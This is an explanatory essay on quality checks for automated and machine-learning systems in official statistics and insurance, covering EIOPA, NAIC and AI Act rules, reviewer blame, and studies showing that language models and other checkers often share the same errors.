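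Under the opinion, an insurer should first assess how much harm a system could do, considering for example how many customers it affects and how far it acts on its own. A system with little effect needs few controls. For others, EIOPA expects insurers to:

- define who is responsible for what, and when staff should pass a problem upwards
- keep records of the data and methods so that someone else could reproduce the results
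- monitor accuracy during use, including for signs that a model is getting worse
- give regulators a full explanation of the system, and customers a plain one if they ask
- let customers complain and seek redress, for which existing procedures will usually do

The actuarial function is responsible for controls on AI within its field, such as calculating reserves. An annex gives examples of records for higher-risk systems. One example lists the roles and responsibilities of everyone who designed and introduced the model. At Transamerica, such a record would have shown that one junior analyst had built the models the company was selling.

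EIOPA accepts that some systems can't be fully explained, and allows insurers to compensate with other measures, such as more human oversight. This is a weak point because a reviewer who can't see how a system reached its answer has less to check the answer against, and automation bias makes it easy to accept.

It is also not entirely clear which models count as AI. EIOPA cites European Commission guidelines that place some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition. The Actuarial Association of Europe wants confirmation that generalised linear models, a related method that insurers have long used for pricing, are outside it too. If they are, two insurers could charge the same customer the same price under different rules because one used a generalised linear model and the other used decision trees. The difference may be small in practice, since EIOPA points out that insurance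 law already requires suitable controls on all mathematical models. EIOPA plans to review how national regulators supervise AI from August 2027, two years after its opinion.

In December 2023 the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, made up of the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. It states that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, and that insurers should have a written programme for governing their use of AI, with senior managers who answer to the board. It also covers checks on outside suppliers and the documents a regulator may ask to see. The bulletin has no force in a state until that state issues it.

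The evaluation tool that the regulators planned to pilot in 2026 would give them a standard way to ask for this information. Its four parts cover how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems and the data that go into them. This would help a regulator find the responsible manager, but would be less useful for finding out whether that manager's staff catch many errors.

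The EU's AI Act has the most specific rules on human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an answer and stop the system. An insurer using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

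Under the original act, these duties were to apply to life and health insurance from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Do statistics offices need their own AI ethics rules?

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include producing official statistics, so an office that uses a model to code survey answers has no equivalent set of duties under it. UNECE has developed a separate framework for responsible AI in official statistics. *International Framework on the Responsible AI for Official Statistics*, a 2023 conference abstract, argues that the framework is needed because statistics offices are under pressure to keep up with private companies that already offer timely figures, and a model introduced badly in a hurry could violate privacy, reinforce biases or support harmful decisions. According to The Living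 Library, the framework sets out principles such as fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, with guidelines and examples.

Florian Dumpert of Germany's statistics office disagrees that his country needs anything of the kind. He and his colleagues reviewed the international frameworks, including UNECE's, and drew six risks from them. They then asked whether existing German law and European quality rules already dealt with each one:

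| Risk | What already addresses it, according to Dumpert |
|---|---|
| Wrong statistics | Quality rules on accuracy and sound methods |
| Profiles of individual people | A 1983 constitutional ruling on the census, and statistics law |
| Responsibility passing to an algorithm | Law and quality rules |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Law and quality rules |
| Stronger biases | Quality rules on representing every group correctly |
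| Damage to the environment | Nothing comprehensive |

He argues that in law only the statistics office acts, never the algorithm it uses, so the office remains responsible. The office must also document its essential steps so that courts and parliament can review what it did. An extra ethical code written by the office would rank below all of these laws.

This argument is convincing about who is legally responsible in Germany, but it depends on German conditions. With very few exceptions, German offices can't collect a statistic unless parliament has passed a law for it, so legislators have already weighed some of the ethical questions. UNECE writes for many countries, some of which have weaker laws and less independent offices.

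The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. German statistics offices have adopted binding quality rules for machine learning, covering accuracy, robustness, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost. For example, the offices ask staff to document why they chose a method. Much of this would fit into an ethical framework, so part of the dispute is about what to call the rules and where they belong.

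Dumpert's argument is weakest on errors about individuals. He considers a wrong job code for one person not critical as long as the published statistics are accurate enough. That is reasonable for a survey table but not for a business register like Spain's, where someone has to answer for a single wrong code even if the national total is accurate.

Dumpert himself adds the condition that offices must strictly implement the law and quality rules. ONS had a code of practice, a regulator and a quality improvement plan for every production area, and its staff had reported the risk in the trade statistics. Another set of principles would probably have made little difference, since the office already knew about the problem and had not acted on it.

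### When the reviewer takes the blame

Requiring a person to review a machine's answers can provide someone to blame without preventing many errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. The person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the organisation that designed or ran it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

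A reviewer can be held responsible for errors they had no time to find. Suppose an office sends a reviewer 400 machine-coded cases a day, 10% of which are wrong, and a proper check takes five minutes. In eight hours the reviewer can check 96 cases, which will contain about 10 of the 40 errors. Even if the reviewer catches all of those, about 30 wrong codes will be approved each day. If the reviewer's name is on all 400 cases, the records will attribute those 30 errors to the reviewer, although nobody could have checked every case in the time available.

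The New York address-list workers and the coders of US death records faced such pressure. Investigators who checked only who had approved each record would have blamed these workers and missed the instructions and incentives behind their mistakes.

The AI Act requires reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support, and EIOPA asks for sufficient training. These requirements would rule out the worst arrangements, such as a reviewer who isn't allowed to override the machine. But neither the Act nor EIOPA sets a maximum caseload or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an insurer could train its reviewers well and still give them 72 seconds per case.

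Another option is to let reviewers decline to judge a case. An actuary who lacks the information to judge an insurer's reserves can decline to give an opinion, and the regulator will see that. Reviewers of automated codes could similarly be allowed to mark a case "not checked". In the example, the office would then have 96 checked cases and 304 unchecked ones instead of 400 apparent approvals. This would stop the office from claiming checks that never took place, although it would not correct any more codes.

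A more far-reaching answer is to place responsibility higher up. The SEC did this in the Transamerica case, when it penalized the companies and two executives but not the analyst who made the errors. EIOPA's opinion also places a duty on the board. Managers decide how many reviewers to hire, which cases to send them and how long each case should take, so it is fair that they answer for the results.

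Knowing about a problem and having the power to act on it are better grounds for blame than a signature or a title. McEntarfer held the top job at BLS but could not alter the job figures, did not set the agency's budget and had arrived too late to prevent some of the revisions held against her. Blaming her for the numbers was much like blaming the reviewer. Beman, by contrast, knew about the audit's warning, had the authority to act and had agreed to do so.

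Offices could protect reviewers by no longer attaching names to automated decisions, but it would then be harder to find out who had ignored a warning. Under Dumpert's principle that the office is always responsible, a court knows whom to hold liable, but the office doesn't know which manager has to fix the problem.

A better record would help both reviewers and managers. For each batch of cases, an office could log who set the confidence threshold and the caseload, how long reviewers spent, what share of planted errors they caught and which concerns they raised. A reviewer who carelessly approved a wrong code would still have to answer for it, but a manager who assigned a reviewer 400 five-minute checks in an eight-hour day would have to answer for the 304 that the reviewer had no time to do.

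## Which older checks work on machine learning systems

Most of the checks in this history date from when clerks or programs with hand-written rules did the work. Each check assumes that the work goes wrong in particular ways, and a machine-learning system may fail differently.

### Two checkers who make the same mistake

Checking work by repeating it relies on the two workers making errors independently. Suppose each worker gets 5% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5% × 5% = 0.25% of cases, or 250 in a file of 100,000. If the second worker still gets 5% wrong overall but makes half of the same errors as the first, both are wrong on 2.5% of cases, or 2,500, which is ten times as many.

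Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checkers with error rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>:

share both get wrong = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. In the example, where they share half their errors, ρ is about 0.47.

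Table-makers knew about this problem long before computers. In *The calculating engine* (1834), Lardner, who according to Swade got most of his technical material from Babbage, advised that the surest check was to have separate people do the same calculation, preferably by different methods. But he warned that people working separately often made exactly the same mistake. De Prony had sometimes received the same wrong number from three or more of his human calculators. Two people separately calculated a star's position for the Astronomical Society's catalogue and got the same wrong figure. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error and recalculated the position, but he got that figure too. He found the mistake only when he went through the calculation again.

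Some tables that looked independent had a common source. Six errors in logarithms printed at Gouda in 1628 reappeared in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, and in others from Paris, Berlin, Florence and China. Publishers had evidently copied from one another, so anyone comparing two of these tables would have thought the wrong values were confirmed.

Truly separate work could still be very effective. Comparing Taylor's 1792 logarithms with an independently calculated French manuscript exposed 19 errors in Taylor, 18 of them mistakes in carrying. A second person is unlikely to forget a carry in the same place, but anyone using the same method will meet the same difficult step, which is probably why Lardner recommended different methods.

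### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and told the students not to discuss the work. Once each version had passed 200 trial cases, they ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

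Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. One version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed on the same case about twice, but they did so 325 times.

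Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points are also in a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't think the written instructions caused either fault.

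A second program would still have been useful. Their figures imply that an average version failed on about 702 cases in a million and an average pair failed together on about 13, so a second version would have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures by disagreeing with it. This average slightly overstates the benefit, because one weak version produced half of all the failures, mostly on its own. In the pair that failed together 325 times, the Virginia version would have exposed only about 65% of the California version's failures.

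Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems, which run several separately written versions of a program, may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not claim that the method never works. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they repeated that they had examined only whether versions fail independently.

### How often language models agree on a wrong answer

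Language models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, which would give them a common source, as the logarithm tables had. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

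A comparison flags every case where two answers differ, even if both are wrong, so an error passes only when both checkers give the same wrong answer. In the earlier example, two checkers who share half their errors are both wrong on 2.5% of cases. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those, 1.5% of all cases pass with an undetected error. If their errors were independent and they gave the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both were wrong, the figure would be about 0.08%.

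Taking a majority vote of several models helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting doesn't show which one.

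Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, an office that measures only the correlations between pairs of its models may underestimate how often they all fail together.

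Some apparent shared errors may be faults in the questions or the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises this possibility after finding that four models all failed on six of 46 science questions. An office would have the same problem if its gold standard contained wrong codes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions a panel of k models is worth. If φ is the average correlation between their errors, the number is:

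k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent voters with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

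People share errors too. In the study of the three-way scheme for US death records, about a quarter of the errors the expert found were in codes that two coders had agreed on. Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models were on the same kind of items. That estimate comes from simulated panels of ten drawn from 100 people's answers, and the majority answer among those 100 was also treated as the correct one. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the finding that the models' errors overlap.

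### One model checking another

Choosing a checker from a different family, meaning a group of related models, usually from one company, may do little to prevent both models from accepting the same false statement. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

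The effect was small because, in the formula, part of the overlap in errors depends only on how often each model is wrong. For two checkers with 5% error rates, lowering the correlation from 0.47 to 0.37 reduces the cases both get wrong from 2.5% to about 2%. An office should therefore consider a checker's accuracy as well as who made it.

Using one model's answers to measure another's accuracy is riskier. Kim and colleagues found that using a model as the answer key overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the key model, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones. Suppose a coding model is 80% accurate and the model that supplies the key is 90% accurate. Both are wrong on 8% of cases, including 6% where they give the same wrong code. Both are right on 78%, so they agree on 84%, and the office measures the coding model's accuracy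 as 84% instead of 80%.

If their errors had been independent, both would have been right on only 72% of cases and both wrong on 2%. The office would then have estimated the accuracy at between 72% and 74%, which is too low. Without a gold standard from people, the office can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

A model can still be a worthwhile checker. If it shares half of another model's errors, it can expose the other half, about as many as Statistics Sweden expected a person doing dependent verification to find, and probably at a much lower cost. But agreement between the two models does not prove that a result is correct. Using agreement to decide which cases people review could also work poorly, because the errors that both models make would be among the cases treated as safe.

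Gorbett and colleagues also trained a program to find shared errors among the statements both models accepted. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data. On new kinds of data, this fell to between 64% and 66%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Statistical programs written by AI

Language models have made it cheap to write a program more than once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, so the method was largely limited to safety-critical systems, and that people have begun to experiment with generating many versions. A statistics office could have AI write its weighting program twice, run both versions on a million invented records and investigate every difference, without needing to know the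 right answers in advance.

A large number of test cases is useful because a rare fault easily survives a short test. One of the 27 radar programs had a fault that caused 231 failures in a million cases. The chance of that fault staying hidden through 200 random cases is:

(1 − 0.000231)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 95%

An office would need about 13,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. The office could run that many through two programs quickly, but could hardly work them all out by hand.

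Two AI-written versions of a program may share more faults than two written by people, because language models often choose the same wrong answer in tests. The radar experiment didn't test this, since people wrote all its programs. But the faults those programs shared included errors in borderline cases and an overlooked possibility, so a reviewer could test AI-written versions on similar cases. For a weighting program, these could include a household with no adults, a region with one respondent and a missing age.

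Comparing two versions of a program also misses mistakes in the instructions that both follow. Two programs written from ONS's faulty instructions for producer prices could have agreed on the wrong index. Somebody has to review the instructions and work out a few results by a different method. For example, survey weights should add up to the known population, however the program calculates them.

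An AI-written program is easier to check than an AI model that assigns the codes itself. A statistician can read the program's rules line by line, and an ordinary program gives the same record the same answer every time. If an office uses AI to write the program but not to run it, its established software checks still apply, including comparing results from the old and new versions.

### When a right answer has no known form

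Differencing works because a correct table of squares has a pattern that a wrong entry disturbs. Codes for job titles have no such pattern. If a model gives a nurse the code for a care assistant, the codes before and after it in the file don't help reveal the error, because they belong to other people.

Editing rules need less regularity, but they catch an error only if it produces a combination of answers that can't be right. A rule might reject a surgeon aged 16, but it would accept a 40-year-old nurse miscoded as a care assistant. Rules may catch a smaller share of a model's errors than of a clerk's. A model that uses age and education to predict occupation will tend to choose codes that fit them, so its errors are likely to look plausible.

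Offices can, however, write rules about how a model's answers should relate to one another. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so an office can detect the error without an answer key. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. If both also accept the true statement in six of those pairs, their contradictions reveal six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true statement and avoids a contradiction, so the rule can't show that both are wrong. If both reject it, the rule can't distinguish their answers from those of two models that are right.

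A coding office could run a similar test by rewording an answer without changing its meaning. If "I teach in a primary school" and "primary school teacher" get different codes, at least one is probably wrong. The test misses the error if both get the same wrong code.

Differencing has a closer counterpart in insurance pricing, where the output is a number. UNECE describes plots that show how a prediction changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. An insurer could calculate the price for a driver at every age from 18 to 80 and look for jumps. A price that rises by £200 between ages 46 and 47 and then falls back would need an explanation. UNECE warns that these plots assume the chosen input is unrelated to the others. For example, if the insurer changed a driver's age from 60 to 18 but left 40 years of driving experience, it would be testing the model on somebody who can't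 exist.

### Sampling a machine that changes

Random sampling depends the least of the older checks on how a machine works. Puts and colleagues explain why with an example from Deming. The owner of a bolt-making machine can ask how many bolts in a particular box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine produces on average.

The first question concerns a fixed set of bolts, so a random sample from the box can answer it even if nobody understands the machine. Checkers can likewise use a random sample to estimate how many of this year's codes are wrong, whether clerks, rules or a neural network assigned them. The checkers must still be able to recognise a wrong code.

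The second question also covers bolts the machine hasn't made yet, so the answer depends on the machine continuing to work the same way. Similarly, UNECE says that a machine learning system's measured accuracy applies only to new data that come from the same source and follow the same patterns as the test data, so an office has to keep monitoring the accuracy. A clerk's work can change too, but a software update can change every code overnight.

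Suppose a model gets 5% of codes wrong until the supplier updates it at the start of October, and 15% wrong after that. The error rate for the whole year is 7.5%, which may look like a modest decline in accuracy. If the office checks 400 cases spread evenly over the year, only 100 date from after the update. From those 100 alone, the office would estimate the new error rate at between about 8% and 22%. That is enough to show that something is wrong, but the office can only make this estimate if it knows the date at which to split the sample.

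Offices can apply acceptance sampling to a machine learning system by treating each version of the model as a new lot and checking a fresh sample before accepting its work. This works only if the supplier announces its updates. New kinds of data arrive without notice, so offices have to look for them in held-back samples.

### Quality frameworks for algorithms

UNECE's machine-learning project also produced the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms. Yung, Tam and colleagues (2022) explain that existing quality frameworks mostly deal with published statistics, while offices mainly consider machine learning for intermediate steps such as coding. The new framework therefore adds to the old ones and does not replace them. ISI, the International Statistical Institute, lists its five criteria in the outline of a conference talk. An older kind of check is relevant to each:

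| Criterion | What an office needs to know | Older check |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | How the details of a case affect the answer | Change one detail and compare the results |
| Accuracy | How close the answers are to the truth | Compare a sample with a gold standard |
| Reproducibility | Whether the same data and method give the same result | Repeat the run |
| Timeliness | How long the work takes, including preparation | Time a trial on real work |
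| Cost-effectiveness | Whether the results justify the cost | Compare the full cost with the existing method |

Criteria such as accuracy and ease of explanation can conflict. UNECE notes that a single decision tree is easy to explain, while a combination of many trees may be more accurate but is harder to follow. Ease of explanation depends more on a model's complexity than on its type, so a traditional regression with enough terms can also be hard to explain.

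The framework also distinguishes between the accuracy of individual records, of the spread of values and the relationships between them, and of the final estimate. If a model codes 50 nurses as care assistants and 50 care assistants as nurses, the totals are still correct but 100 records are wrong. UNECE adds that an office should publish an estimate of uncertainty with its final figure. Some machine-learning methods have no formula for this uncertainty, but the office can estimate it by repeating the calculation on many resampled versions of the data and measuring how much the result varies.

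Germany's statistics office added a sixth criterion, robustness, which earlier frameworks did not treat as a separate dimension (Saidani and Dumpert, 2024, *Quality Dimensions of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*). Puts and colleagues describe it as whether a model can cope with changes in the population. Sampling relies on the unstated assumption that the process is stable, so a separate criterion seems sensible. A model could score well on the other five criteria in a trial and still fail when employers begin to use new job titles.

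The German scheme has two further aspects, fairness and the routine work of running and maintaining models, which affect most of the six. *Quality aspects of machine learning in official statistics* (Dumpert and Saidani, 2024) describes guidelines for measuring whether an office complies.

Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting algorithmic fairness to quality dimensions in machine learning in official statistics*, want fairness to be a separate quality dimension. They argue that treating it only as a legal or ethical matter influences which groups an office examines. They also suggest using machine learning to search for groups that a model treats badly, which could find some that nobody had thought to check.

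Overall accuracy can easily hide such a group. Suppose a model codes the jobs of 9,000 native speakers with 97% accuracy and those of 1,000 other people, who phrase their answers differently, with 77% accuracy. It is right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, or 95%. An office that reported only this figure would not know that the second group's error rate was nearly eight times the first group's.

A separate line for fairness in every quality report would make it harder to overlook than a general instruction to consider it everywhere. But equal error rates wouldn't guarantee fair statistics. If one group's errors cancel out while another's all move people into lower-paid occupations, only the second group's published figures will be badly wrong, so the office needs to look at the direction of errors as well as their number.

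### How far the comparison goes

Puts and colleagues argue that statistical offices can build on what they already know about errors in surveys. The training data are a sample from a population, so they can leave out some kinds of people or businesses. The codes that people assign to the cases in that sample are measurements, which can be wrong. A trained model is an estimate based on this imperfect sample. If an office finds few warehouse workers in its training data, it can collect more cases, much as it would if a survey had missed them.

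German researchers, including Saidani, had called this translation from surveys to machine learning a challenge. Puts and colleagues agree and expect gaps in their own scheme. One difficulty is that survey methods try to measure each source of error, but it can be hard to tell how much one mislabelled example changes a model's later answers.

A more basic objection is that people designed the older checks to catch familiar mistakes, such as a clerk swapping digits, punching a column too far to the right or stopping too soon when reading the instructions. A learned system can fail in ways that nobody has seen a clerk fail. UNECE cites a system that appeared to predict the risk of pneumonia from X-ray images but had learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine. Doctors usually used portable machines for patients in critical condition, so the type of machine was a good clue to who was seriously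 ill.

Checking a sample of that system's answers from the same hospital could have shown high accuracy, and so could comparing them with the answers of a second model that had learned the same shortcut. The system would still have become unreliable once the hospital began using portable machines for other patients. This supports the objection to relying on accuracy checks alone, but older methods can still be useful. One of them, changing one thing at a time, could have exposed the fault before the hospital changed how it used the machines.

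An office can test a job-coding model the same way, by changing details that shouldn't affect the code, such as the interviewer's number or whether the answer came from a paper form. If the code changes, the model has probably learned something about how the office collects its data instead of what the person does for a living.
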